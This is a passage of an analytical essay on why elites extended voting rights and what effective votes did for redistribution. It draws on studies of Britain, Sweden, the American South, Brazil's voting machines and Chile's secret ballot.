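Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argued that elites gave people the vote even when they expected new voters to tax them, because they feared revolution and could not make the poor believe any smaller offer. An elite can promise higher wages or poor relief while crowds are protesting, then break that promise once they go home. Giving people the vote is more credible because it lets them set taxes themselves in later years.

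Suppose a poor worker earns 5 a year and the highest workable tax on the rich would add 2. A successful revolt would destroy nearly half the economy and leave her with 6 a year. Democracy would give her 7 every year, so she prefers it to revolt. If the elite keeps power, it pays her the extra 2 only in years when a revolt is possible. Suppose a revolt is possible now but will be possible in only one future year in ten, and she values next year's income at 90% of this year's. The elite's offer is then worth about 5.4 a year to her, so she revolts unless she gets the vote. If a revolt were possible in six future years out of ten, the offer would be worth about 6.3, and she would accept it without the vote.

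A permanently strong workers' movement can make democracy less likely, because the elite has to keep redistributing income to workers even without it. Acemoglu and Robinson use this argument to explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, introduced social insurance long before it had a fully democratic government.

The British and Swedish reforms give the theory some support. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced the 1832 reform, said he was reforming "to preserve, and not to overthrow". Riots in Hyde Park preceded the 1867 Act. In Sweden, the Conservatives conceded reform in 1918, when an economic crisis and workers' protests followed the revolutions abroad. Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report similar responses to revolutionary threats elsewhere in nineteenth-century Europe.

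But the theory fits some reforms badly. In the basic model, giving the vote to a minority of the poor is useless because they still couldn't set taxes. Yet the 1832 Act left about 93% of adults without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that a version with a middle class could explain gradual reform. They also assume that an elite cannot take the vote back, although France took it from 2.8 million men in 1850, soon after introducing universal male suffrage. They attribute votes for women mostly to changing social values, so the theory doesn't explain how half of the eventual electorate gained the vote.

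### The riots of 1830–31

Aidt and Franck tested the theory with the Swing riots, in which landless farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and extorted money from farmers. The riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and peaked that November, between a general election in the summer and another the following spring. The second election was effectively a referendum on the reform bill, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed.

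They counted how many of 2,818 riots took place within 10 km of each of England's 244 constituencies. Among constituencies with similar voting records and local conditions, each additional riot raised the share of seats won by the Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no clear effect. The places that later had more riots had not elected more Whigs in the summer of 1830, so they probably weren't just areas that already favoured reform.

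The size of the effect is less certain. The reformers' average share of seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the two elections, and Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this increase to the riots on their basic estimate. That seems generous, because the average constituency had 9.5 riots nearby, and at 0.47 points each they would account for about 4.5 points, or a third of the rise. Other methods gave estimates two to five times as large. One of these used travel time from the Kent village where the riots began, because the riots spread along the roads for reasons that had little to do with party politics.

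The labourers who rioted did not get the vote in 1832, although fear may have persuaded existing voters to support a reform that gave power to others. Aidt and Franck suggest that voters hoped a limited reform would separate radical leaders from the poor. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, by contrast, the people who threaten the elite get the vote and, with it, the power to tax the elite.

Members of parliament also responded to riots differently from voters. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied the vote of March 1831, when the reform bill passed its second reading by 302 to 301. Violent unrest in cities made members somewhat more likely to support the bill, but rural riots did not. Most members did not live in the constituencies they represented, which may be why rural riots affected them less than they affected voters. Petitions and peaceful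 agitation mattered more than violence, and some members voted for reform because their areas stood to gain seats. With a majority of one, almost any of these influences could have decided the result, so the vote can't show that fear of revolution was the main cause.

### Reform as a contest between elites

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels argue that suffrage reform was mainly a conflict between rich groups. Industrialisation enriched many people who had little say in a state run by landowners. They wanted political rights to protect their property and profits from that state, and had no particular wish to help the poor. If this is right, extending the vote may leave two elites sharing power and produce little redistribution.

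The economists Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offer another reason an elite might gain from a wider vote. When few people vote, parties can win by giving favours to a narrow majority. As more people vote, the same favours win too little support, and parties do better by offering public goods such as clean water. Suppose a government has 100 to spend and there are 100 voters. A party can give 51 of them almost 2 each, which they would prefer to a water system worth 1.2 to every voter. With 1,000 voters, it can give a majority only about 0.2 each, so the water system wins more support. The original voters' average benefit rises from 1 to 1.2, so they gain from the wider vote even though no one threatened them.

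Parliament's actions after 1832 are quite consistent with a contest between elites. In 1846 it repealed the Corn Laws, which had benefited landowners by keeping grain prices high. Many Tories who opposed the repeal thought the Reform Act had given urban manufacturers too much power. *The Political Economics of Growth, Labor Control and Coercion* (Lindgren, Pettersson-Lidbom and Tyrefors, 2017) describes how Sweden's reform of local voting in 1862–63 also moved formal power from landowners to industrialists without giving workers an equal voice.

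Competition between elites explains the later reforms less well. Acemoglu and Robinson found little sign that the British middle class wanted workers to vote in 1867. One opponent of reform, Lord Elcho, warned that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich". Party advantage does not explain the 1867 Act well either. Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives, who were strongest in the countryside, increased the electorate by 145% in the towns and only 45% in the counties, and lost the next election. Elite competition therefore probably explains more of the 1832 reform, while pressure from below explains more of the 1867 and 1918 reforms.

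### Employment law, schools and spending

If votes protect the people who hold them, British workers should have gained more after 1867 than after 1832. Employment law is the clearest case. Until 1875, a worker who broke an employment contract committed a crime under the Master and Servant laws. Naidu and Yuchtman (2013), in *Coercive contract enforcement*, found that prosecutions increased when the textile, iron and coal industries were booming. Workers could then most easily find better pay elsewhere, so employers had the most reason to use the courts to keep them. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalties, wages rose more in the counties that had seen more prosecutions.

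Acemoglu and colleagues link the repeal to the extension of the vote to workers and the legalisation of their organisations. Workers therefore gained formal and informal power at about the same time, and it is hard to say which mattered more. The statistical evidence on prosecutions is also only moderately strong. Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced the original tables, but the results held up in only half of their additional checks. For example, the results weakened when the researchers accounted for year-to-year changes specific to each region.

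Public services expanded too. An Act of 1870 committed the government to schooling for all, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% to 100% by 1900. Between 1906 and 1914, a Liberal government introduced state pensions, health insurance and unemployment insurance. Acemoglu and Robinson report that taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to about 19% in 1927, although the war accounts for some of that increase.

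Acemoglu and Robinson also argue that the wider vote helped reduce inequality, since the Gini coefficient in England and Wales rose from 0.40 in 1823 to 0.63 in 1871 and fell to 0.44 by 1901. Redistribution is unlikely to explain much of the fall, because most of it came before the Liberal welfare reforms, when most adults still had no vote. A growing supply of skilled workers, which they mention as another cause, could have narrowed the gap in earnings anyway. Historians also dispute the figures.

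In Sweden, the timing seems more consistent with the vote causing redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson cite data showing no redistribution before 1920 and a jump afterwards. But Bengtsson and Morgan compared Sweden with Brazil in *Does Democratization Cause Redistribution?* and concluded that democratisation was neither necessary nor sufficient for redistributive reform. Undemocratic governments also introduced welfare programmes to win over protest movements, as Acemoglu and Robinson's model predicts when the threat of revolt is frequent. This suggests that some of the redistribution attributed to the vote may have resulted from pressure by protest movements.

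### Mass armies and taxes on the rich

Very high taxes on top incomes came with the First World War. Britain's top rate of income tax was about 8% in 1914, thirty years after Parliament had extended the vote to most men. It was above 50% by the spring of 1918, before the first election under that year's wider franchise, and 60% by 1920. The top rate of tax on estates rose from 8% in 1894 to 40% in 1919.

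Scheve and Stasavage found a similar pattern in other countries in their studies of income and inheritance taxes. Governments that raised mass armies for the world wars increased their top rates much more than those that did not. Extending the vote had little consistent effect on top rates. Sweden stayed out of the First World War but introduced universal suffrage when it ended, and its top rates rose much less than Britain's in those years.

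According to a summary on Newswise, a press-release site, their book *Taxing the Rich* (2016) explains this by people's ideas of fairness. Drawing on 20 countries over 200 years, it argues that people support high taxes on the rich when they think the state has given the rich an unfair advantage, not simply when inequality is high. Conscription created such an advantage because young men without property risked their lives, while owners of capital were often too old to fight and could profit from war contracts. Politicians on the left could then demand the "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men.

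The urgent need for money in wartime is a simpler explanation for higher taxes, but it doesn't explain why governments raised rates on the rich so much more than on everyone else. A greater problem is that mass war gave ordinary people more bargaining power in several ways at once. Governments needed soldiers and munitions workers, feared revolution, and promised votes. Scheve and Stasavage's comparison of countries can separate the effects of war and suffrage better than it can separate fairness from this bargaining power. A government might tax the rich because voters think it fair, or because it fears that soldiers will refuse to fight.

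Voting rights may also have been necessary but not sufficient. Russia mobilised millions of men under the Tsar and then had a revolution. In countries with elections, voters could push peacefully for taxes that reflected equal sacrifice. But elections alone were not enough, as Scheve and Stasavage's figures on wealth in France before the war showed.

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Massimiliano Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2014) studied 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000 and argued that railways made mass armies possible in the nineteenth century by allowing governments to move and supply them. They found little evidence that the French Revolution, the usual explanation for mass conscription, was the turning point. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike accurately from a distance made mass armies less useful. If the three researchers are right, the soldiers'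 leverage depended on a technology that has since changed. Advanced AI could reduce the need for workers as well as soldiers.

### Town meetings and elected councils in Sweden

Sweden's reform of local government allows a cleaner test because it gave everyone an equal vote but let some districts choose between an elected council and direct democracy. From 1919, rural districts with more than 1,500 inhabitants had to elect a council. Smaller ones could do the same or keep their traditional town meeting, where residents gathered at least three times a year to vote directly on taxes and spending. *Democracy, Redistribution, and Political Participation* (Tyrefors Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom, 2014) compares districts just above and below the threshold from 1919 to 1938. A district with 1,490 people should otherwise be much like one with 1,510, and local politicians could not easily falsify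 the count because the church kept the population registers.

Many small districts had also chosen councils, so only about one in six districts just below the threshold still held town meetings. Even so, average welfare spending per person was 8–11% lower just below the threshold than just above it. Because so few districts account for this gap, the effect in each must have been much larger. Tyrefors Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom summarise the effect as councils spending 40–60% more on welfare. But in their main estimates with control variables, town meetings spent 39–53% less than councils, which means that councils spent at least 60% more.

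Residents had the same right to vote in districts with direct democracy as in those with elected councils, but only the elected councils came close to broad participation. Average attendance was 14% at the direct-democracy meetings with recorded figures, while turnout in most council elections was above 50%. The meeting's chairman, who often belonged to the local elite, controlled the agenda. Votes were normally open, and although anyone present could demand a secret ballot, a farm worker might hesitate to do so in front of his employer.

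Attendance could also have been low because going to a meeting takes more time than casting a ballot. Tyrefors Hinnerich and Pettersson-Lidbom think elite capture was at least part of the cause, because districts with councils had similar problems when only one party or list stood, as happened in about 19% of local elections. These districts had lower turnout, fewer members of unions and other popular movements, and lower welfare spending than districts where several parties competed. This comparison is weaker than the one at the population threshold, since a district with only one party may differ in other ways, such as having one dominant employer.

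The extra welfare money went to unemployed people and their families, who were more likely than other poor people to belong to organised groups. Elderly people, widows and disabled people who depended permanently on poor relief received no more under councils than under town meetings, and they could not vote until 1945.

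## The American South: Black voters excluded and readmitted

Black men in the American South gained the vote after the Civil War (1861–65) and had lost it almost everywhere by the early twentieth century. Black Southerners regained it in 1965. From 1870 on, the Fifteenth Amendment forbade states to deny anyone the vote because of race, so participation collapsed and recovered under the same national constitution. The South therefore shows the effects of both losing and gaining the vote.

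During Reconstruction, when the Union army occupied the defeated states, Black men voted in large numbers. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu 2012) reports that turnout among eligible Black men in 1876 was 75% in Louisiana and 78% in South Carolina. In South Carolina's 1868 legislature, 74 of the 128 members were Black. Republican officials levied property taxes to pay for public schools, partly because they had no hope of giving land to former slaves.

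### How Southern states removed Black voters

Federal troops gradually withdrew in the 1870s. The Ku Klux Klan and similar groups terrorised Black voters, and the Democrats, the party of the white elite, regained control of the state governments. Black voting fell but did not end. In the 1880s, the Democrats' rivals still won between a third and a half of the vote for governor, and federal prosecutors still brought cases over election fraud and violence. Then a bill to increase federal supervision of elections failed in 1890, and in 1894 Congress repealed the enforcement laws of the 1870s. Southern states could then restrict the vote by law with little fear of federal intervention.

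Because of the Fifteenth Amendment, the new laws did not mention race. Under poll taxes, voters had to show a receipt for payment before they could register. The tax was at most $2, but it was often due six to nine months before the election, and some states demanded payment for every earlier year of residence as well. A Black worker earned about $66 a year in 1880, so one year's tax could take 3% of his income, and five years of unpaid tax could take 15%.

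Literacy tests usually required applicants to read part of the state or national constitution. Some states exempted men whose ancestors could vote, or men who understood a passage read aloud to them, as judged by a local official. These exemptions let illiterate white men vote. *Valuing the Vote* (Cascio and Washington 2012) reports that the share of Black Southerners registered to vote stayed below 10% for the next fifty years.

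### Schools, land and wages

Naidu measured the effects of voting restrictions by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border between 1870 and 1920. Such counties usually have similar soil, crops and racial attitudes, but their states passed restrictions at different times, so the comparison is a natural experiment.

| Outcome | Change with each poll tax or literacy test |
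|---|---|
| Turnout for president | 8–12% lower |
| Turnout for governor | 20–22% lower |
| Black teachers per Black child | 10–23% lower |
| White teachers per white child | no clear change |
| Farm value per acre | about 3.5% higher |
| Black population | about 4% lower |

These are percentages of the previous level, so a 20% fall would take turnout from 60% to 48%.

Landowners gained the most. Land became more valuable even though some of its workers had left. Farm output did not clearly rise, which suggests that land was worth more because owners' costs had fallen. Landowners paid less tax for Black schools, and state governments passed laws that made it harder for farm workers to change employers. Poor whites gained little by comparison, and some of them lost the vote too.

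Naidu estimates that Black workers lost the equivalent of at least 15% of their annual income. He inferred this from migration, by calculating how large a pay cut would have driven away as many people as the voting laws did. For example, if a 10% pay cut normally causes 2% of workers to leave, the departure of 4% implies a loss worth 20% of income. The loss includes worse schools and other discrimination as well as any change in pay. In his model, wages rise a little when workers leave, but not enough to make up for the lost public services.

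He puts the landowners' gain at 12%, more than three times the rise in land prices, because the price of land reflects its value to the smallest buyer who finds farming worthwhile, and larger owners gain more. That ratio depends heavily on how unequal large farms were. His measure of this was 1.29, with higher numbers meaning less inequality. A value of 1.5 would have reduced the estimated gain to only 7%.

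The evidence on turnout is stronger than the evidence on land. When Naidu used all Southern counties instead of only those on borders, the effects on turnout and Black schooling were similar. But the effect on land values halved and lost statistical significance, and he no longer found a decline in the Black population. Border comparisons might exaggerate migration if people moved to the next county, although he found similar results using counties one step further from the border. Some states also introduced the secret ballot in the same period, and accounting for this made the estimated effect of poll taxes and literacy tests on Black schooling smaller and less certain.

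Black workers without a vote still had some leverage because they could leave. In 1910, North Carolina's school superintendent, J. Y. Joyner, warned that threats to cut Black schooling would drive the best Black workers out of the state and cause labour problems. The economist Robert Margo found that the risk of losing workers led local governments to provide some schooling for Black children. Migration therefore limited what the elite could take, but much less than the vote had.

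### How the old elite kept control

Acemoglu and Robinson use the South as a leading example of their theory that an elite can make up for lost formal power with informal power. Planters lost formal power through emancipation and Black suffrage but kept much of their land, wealth and local influence. They used these, along with violence, to regain control and preserve an economy of large farms and cheap labour, so they still took much of what the land produced after slavery ended.

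Scholars disagree about how much the voting laws further reduced Black voting. In 1949, the political scientist V. O. Key argued that violence and fraud had largely ended Black voting before the laws passed, and Acemoglu and Robinson take a similar view. Naidu's results are hard to reconcile with this, because a poll tax could not have cut turnout in elections for governor by a fifth if Black voters had already stopped voting.

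A more convincing account is that Democrats used informal power to win back the state governments, but keeping them that way was difficult and risky. They had to rig counts, make deals with Black political leaders and risk federal prosecution at every election. The voting laws made most of this unnecessary. Acemoglu and Robinson's broader argument still holds, but law has a larger role in it. The elite used informal power to regain formal power, which it then used to shut out its opponents.

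The laws also helped the elite in national politics. With little competition at home, Southern landowners had strong representation in Congress and could block federal interference. In the 1930s, Southern Democrats weakened many New Deal welfare programmes that might have made farm workers less dependent on their employers.

### The Voting Rights Act and state spending

The Supreme Court struck down some of the restrictions. It ended exemptions based on ancestry in 1915 and whites-only primaries in 1944. States responded by making literacy tests harder. By then, the tests had little to do with literacy. At federal hearings in Alabama in 1958, 26 of the 33 Black people who complained about their treatment had finished high school, and some had doctorates.

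In March 1965, television viewers saw peaceful civil rights marchers beaten after they set out from Selma, Alabama. Five months later, President Lyndon Johnson signed the Voting Rights Act. It banned literacy tests in the Southern states that used them and let federal examiners register Black voters directly. It also required places with a record of discrimination to get federal approval before changing their voting rules, a procedure called preclearance. Between 1964 and 1968, Black registration rose from 33.8% to 56.5% in the Southern states that had used literacy tests, and from 60% to 71.4% in those that had not.

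Cascio and Washington studied whether the new voters received more public money. They used data on state governments' payments to local governments from 1957 to 1982. Nearly three quarters of this money was for education. In the seven states that had used literacy tests, they measured how much faster these payments grew in counties with larger Black populations. They subtracted the same measure for Arkansas, Florida, Tennessee and Texas, which had no literacy tests in 1965. This removes changes that favoured Black areas across the whole South, such as gains from the civil rights movement.

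Counties received 4–5% more state money per person for each additional 10 percentage points of Black population. In the average county in the literacy-test states, where 29% of residents were Black, the increase was 12.4%. State payments supplied about 37% of local revenue before the Act, so that increase would have added nearly 5% to a local budget. Turnout rose in the same counties, and more Black teenagers stayed in school.

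Black officeholders can't explain most of this increase, because the South had no Black governors in those years and few Black legislators. White politicians changed their behaviour to win Black votes. Governor George Wallace of Alabama promised permanent segregation in 1963, but said in 1971 that the state belonged to both Black and white people. Black voters could benefit without being a majority, because a governor could build a winning coalition by paying for roads and schools in several communities.

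Cascio and Washington had only two years of spending data from before the Act, too few to establish a trend. The effect also shrinks and loses statistical significance if every county counts equally. Cascio and Washington prefer to give more populous counties more weight because they want to know the effect on the average person. They also acknowledge that county totals can't prove that the money reached Black residents.

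### The Black-white wage gap

*The Effect of Political Power on Labor Market Inequality* (Aneja and Avenancio-León, 2019) uses census data from 1950 to 1980 to compare wages in neighbouring areas with and without preclearance. In *Voting rights equal economic progress*, a summary for the research organisation Equitable Growth, Aneja and Avenancio-León report that the Act raised Black men's wages by 5.5 percentage points relative to white men with similar characteristics. They attribute the gains to politicians becoming more responsive to Black voters. Preclearance also raised turnout by 6.5 to 11.5 percentage points per election between 1968 and 1980, according to a summary on the Election Law Blog.

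The Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination by employers, makes the wage result harder to interpret. It applied on both sides of every border, but it could still help explain the difference if it had a larger effect in the places covered by preclearance. Those places had a history of excluding Black voters. If employers there also discriminated more, the ban may have raised Black wages more there, even without any change in voting.

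The gains for Black workers need not have come at white workers' expense. Wright (2020), in *Voting Rights, Deindustrialization, and Republican Ascendancy in the South*, argues that the Voting Rights Act also brought white Southerners economic benefits, and gave the region 25 years of two-party competition. In Bardhan and Mookherjee's model, such competition reduces capture because neither party can be sure of winning.

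### What federal enforcement added

The Fifteenth Amendment was in force both when three quarters of eligible Black men in Louisiana voted and when almost none could register. The main difference was whether the federal government would protect Black voters. During Reconstruction, it could send soldiers. After 1965, its examiners could bypass hostile local officials, and preclearance stopped states from replacing a banned rule with a new one, as they had done for decades.

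Local organising could not fully replace this protection. From 1962, the Voter Education Project, a coalition of civil rights groups, helped register 700,000 new voters across the South in two and a half years. But it met violent resistance in the Deep South, where Black registration was lowest.

*Was Freedom Road a Dead End* (2025) compares parts of the South by how strongly the federal government enforced Reconstruction, measured by the locations of troops and of the Freedmen's Bureau, a federal agency that helped former slaves. It reports that Black people made greater social and economic advances where enforcement was stronger, and that the benefits lasted at least until the early twentieth century. The gains were smaller in cotton-plantation areas. The study suggests that Black political power led to higher property taxes, which paid for more Black schooling.

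Enforcement may also have helped in ways unrelated to elections. Soldiers could protect Black families from violence, and the Bureau helped them find work and housing. In the 1960s, federal officials enforced school desegregation and sent extra education money to poor districts. Cascio and Washington's result remained after they accounted for desegregation and child poverty, so the vote probably had an effect of its own. But no study has observed Southern Black voters after 1965 under the same laws without federal protection, so nobody knows how much they would have gained from the vote alone.

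Federal protection also depended on national politics. In the 1890s, Republicans turned to other issues and gave up enforcing Black voting rights. In 2013, the Supreme Court struck down important parts of the Voting Rights Act in *Shelby County v. Holder*, ending preclearance for nearly all the places it had covered. Aneja and Avenancio-León (2019), in *Disenfranchisement and Economic Inequality*, conclude that the resulting loss of political power was already increasing economic inequality, including in public-sector wages.

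### *Louisiana v. Callais* and the protection that remains

In *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court weakened another part of the Act, Section 2, which voters had used to challenge electoral maps that diluted minority votes. Louisiana's 2022 map had one majority-Black district out of six. After a federal judge found that this probably violated Section 2, the state drew a second. On April 29, 2026, the Court ruled 6–3 that Section 2 had not required the second district, so the state had violated the Constitution by using race to draw it.

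Before this ruling, challengers could win by showing that a map gave minority voters less opportunity to elect the candidates they preferred, even without evidence of intent. They now need evidence that supports a "strong inference" of intentional racial discrimination. They must also separate race from party. If a legislature claims it split up a Black community to help Republicans, challengers must show that another map would help Republicans just as much while treating Black voters better. Such a map may not exist where most Black voters support Democrats.

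The majority reasoned that the Fifteenth Amendment bans only intentional discrimination, so Congress can't use it to ban maps merely because of their effects. It also cited progress since 1965, including higher Black than white turnout in two of the last five presidential elections. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that proving a racial motive would be "nearly impossible" when a state could claim a partisan one. By mid-May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), some states had eliminated majority-minority districts or were considering it.

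Literacy tests, poll taxes, voter intimidation and refusing to count valid votes are still banned. Section 2 still applies where there is strong evidence of intentional discrimination, and Congress could pass new rules that don't depend on race, such as requiring independent commissions to draw congressional districts. Black Southerners can therefore still vote, but states have more freedom to draw districts in which Black votes rarely affect the result. This matters more in legislatures, which also control state budgets, than in elections for governor, which don't use districts and in which white politicians had reason to seek Black votes after 1965. A legislator with a safe seat and few Black constituents has little reason to seek their support.

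## Brazil and Chile: ballots that poor voters could use freely

Many poor people in Brazil and Chile had the legal right to vote long before they could use it effectively. In Brazil, officials discarded about a third of the votes in some elections because people had left their ballots blank or filled them in wrongly. In Chile, landlords could see how their workers voted and dismiss those who disobeyed. Both countries then changed the ballot without changing who was allowed to vote, so researchers could measure the effect of making an existing right usable.

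### Why votes on paper went uncounted

Brazilians vote for individual candidates to their state legislature, and every candidate competes across the whole state. In 1998, voters in São Paulo had to pick one of 1,265 candidates for the state legislature and one of 661 for the lower house of Congress, as well as a governor, a senator and a president. Because no ballot paper could list so many names, voters had to follow written instructions and write in a candidate's name or five-digit number, in a country where 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note.

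A paper ballot counted only if what the voter wrote matched a candidate or party. Fujiwara (2015), in *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health*, reports that in the average municipality in 1994, about 35% of votes for the state legislature were invalid. Some of these were probably protests, but most must have been mistakes, because the figure was 7% in 2002, when the whole country voted by machine. The paper ballot therefore excluded people much as literacy tests did in the American South, although nobody seems to have designed it to do so.

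The machine has a small screen and a keypad like a telephone's. A voter types a candidate's number, sees the candidate's photograph, name and party, and then confirms the choice or starts again. If no candidate has that number, the machine displays a warning. It also shows the contests one at a time, so voters can't put a congressional candidate on the state ballot. They still need to know the number, but they can bring a campaign leaflet that shows it beside the candidate's face. The electoral authority mainly wanted a faster and cheaper count, and the machine's chief designer called the fall in invalid votes a surprise.

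### The 40,500-voter threshold

The authority did not have enough machines for the whole country in 1998, so it gave them to municipalities with more than 40,500 registered voters. Nearly all the others kept using paper ballots. The authority announced this threshold in May 1998 but used registration figures from 1996, so local politicians could not inflate the rolls to qualify. Fujiwara could therefore compare municipalities just above and below the threshold, as in the Swedish study of town meetings. These municipalities had similar incomes, literacy and inequality.

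Just below the threshold, 78% of votes for the state legislature were valid, compared with about 90% just above it. Turnout was the same on both sides, so the extra valid votes came from people who would have voted anyway. No such gap appeared in 1994, when every town used paper, or in 2002, when every town used machines. Machines raised the share of valid votes by 15–18 percentage points in towns with above-median illiteracy and by 9–11 points in the rest, which suggests that less-educated voters benefited most. In the five-person example, discarding the ballots of the two poorest people lowers the tax rate from 70% to 60%, the same result as denying them the right to vote.

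The machines seem to have helped left-wing parties, but the evidence is weak. On a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), the average position of the parties people voted for moved 0.22 points to the left. This estimate halves and becomes very uncertain when Fujiwara compares only towns within 5,000 voters of the threshold. He found a similar shift among the parties that won seats in state legislatures, but the margin of error is so wide that the legislatures might have moved to the right. The machines may also have affected votes in ways unrelated to poverty. Schneider and Senters found in *Winners and Losers of the Ballot* that the machines concentrated votes on viable candidates in the 1998 elections for executive office.

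### Health spending and newborn babies

Fujiwara looked for effects on health care because poor Brazilians depend on the free public system, while about a quarter of the population, mostly richer people, also have access to private care. State governments provide almost 30% of the public system's money. But the threshold applied to towns rather than states, so he needed another way to compare state budgets.

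He compared states that switched to machines at different speeds. For example, in a state where 80% of voters live in towns above the threshold, 80% switched between the 1994 and 1998 elections and the remaining 20% between 1998 and 2002. In a state where only 20% live in such towns, 20% switched in the first period and 80% in the second. If machines increase health spending, it should grow faster in the first state after the 1998 election and in the second after the 2002 election.

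Health spending followed this pattern. Fujiwara estimates that a complete switch to machines raised health care's share of a state's budget by 3.4 percentage points over eight years, from an average of about 10%. In the example, the first state would gain 2.7 points after 1998 and 0.7 after 2002, and the second state the reverse. Few other causes would favour one group of states after one election and the other group after the next. State income and poverty did not follow the pattern, and neither did health spending by municipalities, which hold their elections in different years. The main weakness of this evidence is that Brazil has only 27 states.

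Total state spending did not detectably rise, so the money for health care came from elsewhere in the budget. The only other change Fujiwara could detect was a fall in spending on "administration and planning". That fall may reflect less waste, but it may also include cuts to programmes that poor people used.

Among mothers who had not completed primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, from an average of 36%. The share of their babies weighing less than 2.5 kg fell by about 0.5 percentage points, from an average of 7.7%. The result for birth weight is statistically significant, but the one for prenatal visits is less secure and halves when Fujiwara leaves out four states that used machines everywhere in 1998. He found no clear effect on better-educated mothers, as one would expect if the money went to services used mainly by the poor.

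*Free or fair elections?* (2020) reports that voter registration grew faster in municipalities that used voting machines, and interprets this as a sign that more people were voting twice. The machines had made it harder to falsify the count, so cheating at the polling station became relatively more attractive. Fujiwara, however, found no jump in registration at the threshold. *Free or fair elections?* also concludes that giving poorer people an effective vote does not necessarily increase public spending. This is compatible with Fujiwara's results, which showed a change in what state governments bought but not in how much they spent.

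### Landlords and their tenants' votes in Chile

The large estates of central Chile relied on tenant workers called *inquilinos*, who lived on the landlord's property and often passed their position on to their children. Most were better off than the migrant labourers they would have to join if they lost their place, so the threat of expulsion was powerful. Only literate people could vote, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names, registered them and took them to the polls.

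Until 1958, each party in Chile printed its own ballots, and a voter had to ask for the one he wanted, so anyone nearby could tell how he was voting. Landlords often handed their workers the ballot of the party the landlords preferred, usually the Conservatives or the Liberals, the two parties of the landed elite.

In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2006) explain why parties obtained these votes through landlords instead of buying them from the workers. A landlord can't watch his workers all day, so he pays them more than they could earn elsewhere, and they work hard for fear of losing the job. He can use the same fear to control their votes. Suppose a tenant earns 10 and could earn 7 elsewhere. If he left, he could vote for the party he prefers, which is worth 1 to him, and that party might pay him another 1 for his vote. The total is only 9, so he stays and votes as he is told. The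 landlord gets the vote without raising the tenant's pay and can trade it for money, a seat in Congress or favourable laws. From the 1930s, for example, landlords benefited from a ban on farm workers' unions.

On May 31, 1958, Chile adopted a single official ballot that listed every party's candidates. President Carlos Ibáñez, a populist, had won office in 1952 with the support of a mixed, mostly left-wing coalition. He backed the reform, probably to weaken the traditional parties.

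### Right-wing votes and the price of land

Baland and Robinson compared election results in 246 Chilean municipalities before and after the reform. *The Political Value of Land* (Baland and Robinson 2011) makes the same comparison for land prices, using 1,117 farms advertised in the newspaper *El Mercurio* between August 1956 and December 1960. The table divides municipalities at the median for tenant labour and provinces at the national average.

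| | Less tenant labour | More tenant labour |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing vote, 1957 | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Right-wing vote, 1965 | 15.9% | 18.8% |
| Land price before the reform (pesos per hectare) | 83,000 | 207,000 |
| Land price after the reform (pesos per hectare) | 66,000 | 127,000 |

The right lost 30 points where tenant labour was common and 16 points where it was less common. The 14-point difference is a rough estimate of the effect of ending landlords' control, but the secret ballot may not explain all of it. Most of the fall came after 1961, when the Christian Democrats, a reformist Catholic party, were gaining support in the countryside. The number of votes cast in the average municipality also more than doubled between 1957 and 1965, so some of the change may have come from new voters rather than from tenants who switched parties.

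Land prices help to show what the controlled votes had been worth, because landlords published asking prices for their farms but had little reason to disclose what they received for votes. The price of a farm reflects everything a buyer expects to gain from owning it. If a farm brings in 75 a year from crops and 25 in political favours, a buyer who wants a 5% return will pay 2,000 for it. Once a secret ballot ends the favours, the same farm with the same harvest is worth only 1,500.

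Adjusted for inflation, land prices fell by 39% in provinces with more tenant labour and by 20% in the others. After also accounting for farm size, province and trends over time, Baland and Robinson attribute a fall of 24.8% in the average province to the loss of controlled votes. In the published version (2012), they report a fall of about 26% where ties between landlords and tenants were strongest. Naidu found the reverse in the American South, where land became more valuable after Black workers lost the vote.

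To check the size of the effect, Baland and Robinson used the prices parties paid for votes in Chilean cities around 1915. At those prices, the tenants' own votes were worth about 4–13% of the value of a large estate, or twice that with their spouses' votes. An effect equal to a quarter of the land price therefore seems high, unless landlords also controlled other workers' votes or gained in other ways, such as from the ban on unions. The advertisements also give asking prices, which may differ from what buyers paid.

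Buyers may also have feared that a left-wing government would seize large estates. Baland and Robinson think this unlikely, because a conservative, Jorge Alessandri, won the presidency in 1958, share prices rose slightly after his victory, and until 1967 Chile had no law allowing the state to take farms merely because they were large. But the socialist Salvador Allende lost to Alessandri by only about 33,000 votes out of 1.2 million, so a cautious buyer might well have worried about the next election. If so, effective votes still lowered the price of land, but partly by making land reform more likely.

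### Wealth at the top

Fujiwara's study supports the claim that effective votes can move public money towards services for the poor, and the Chilean studies support the claim that such votes can remove a source of elite income. None of these studies shows that the richest people ended up with a smaller share of wealth. Fujiwara found no detectable change in the Gini coefficient for income in Brazilian states, although his margin of error does not rule out a fall of about 3 points on a 100-point scale. He did not expect a change, because the federal government controls income tax and most cash transfers. Measures of income also usually leave out the value of free health care.

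In Chile, cheaper land reduced landowners' paper wealth, but Baland and Robinson did not measure landowners' other assets or changes in other Chileans' wealth. Landholding became more equal in the Central Valley, where tenant labour was most common, and more concentrated in nine other provinces. Landowners also kept some informal power. Baland and Robinson point out that a secret ballot hides only the vote, so an employer can still dismiss workers for joining a union or a demonstration.

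### Chile up to 1973

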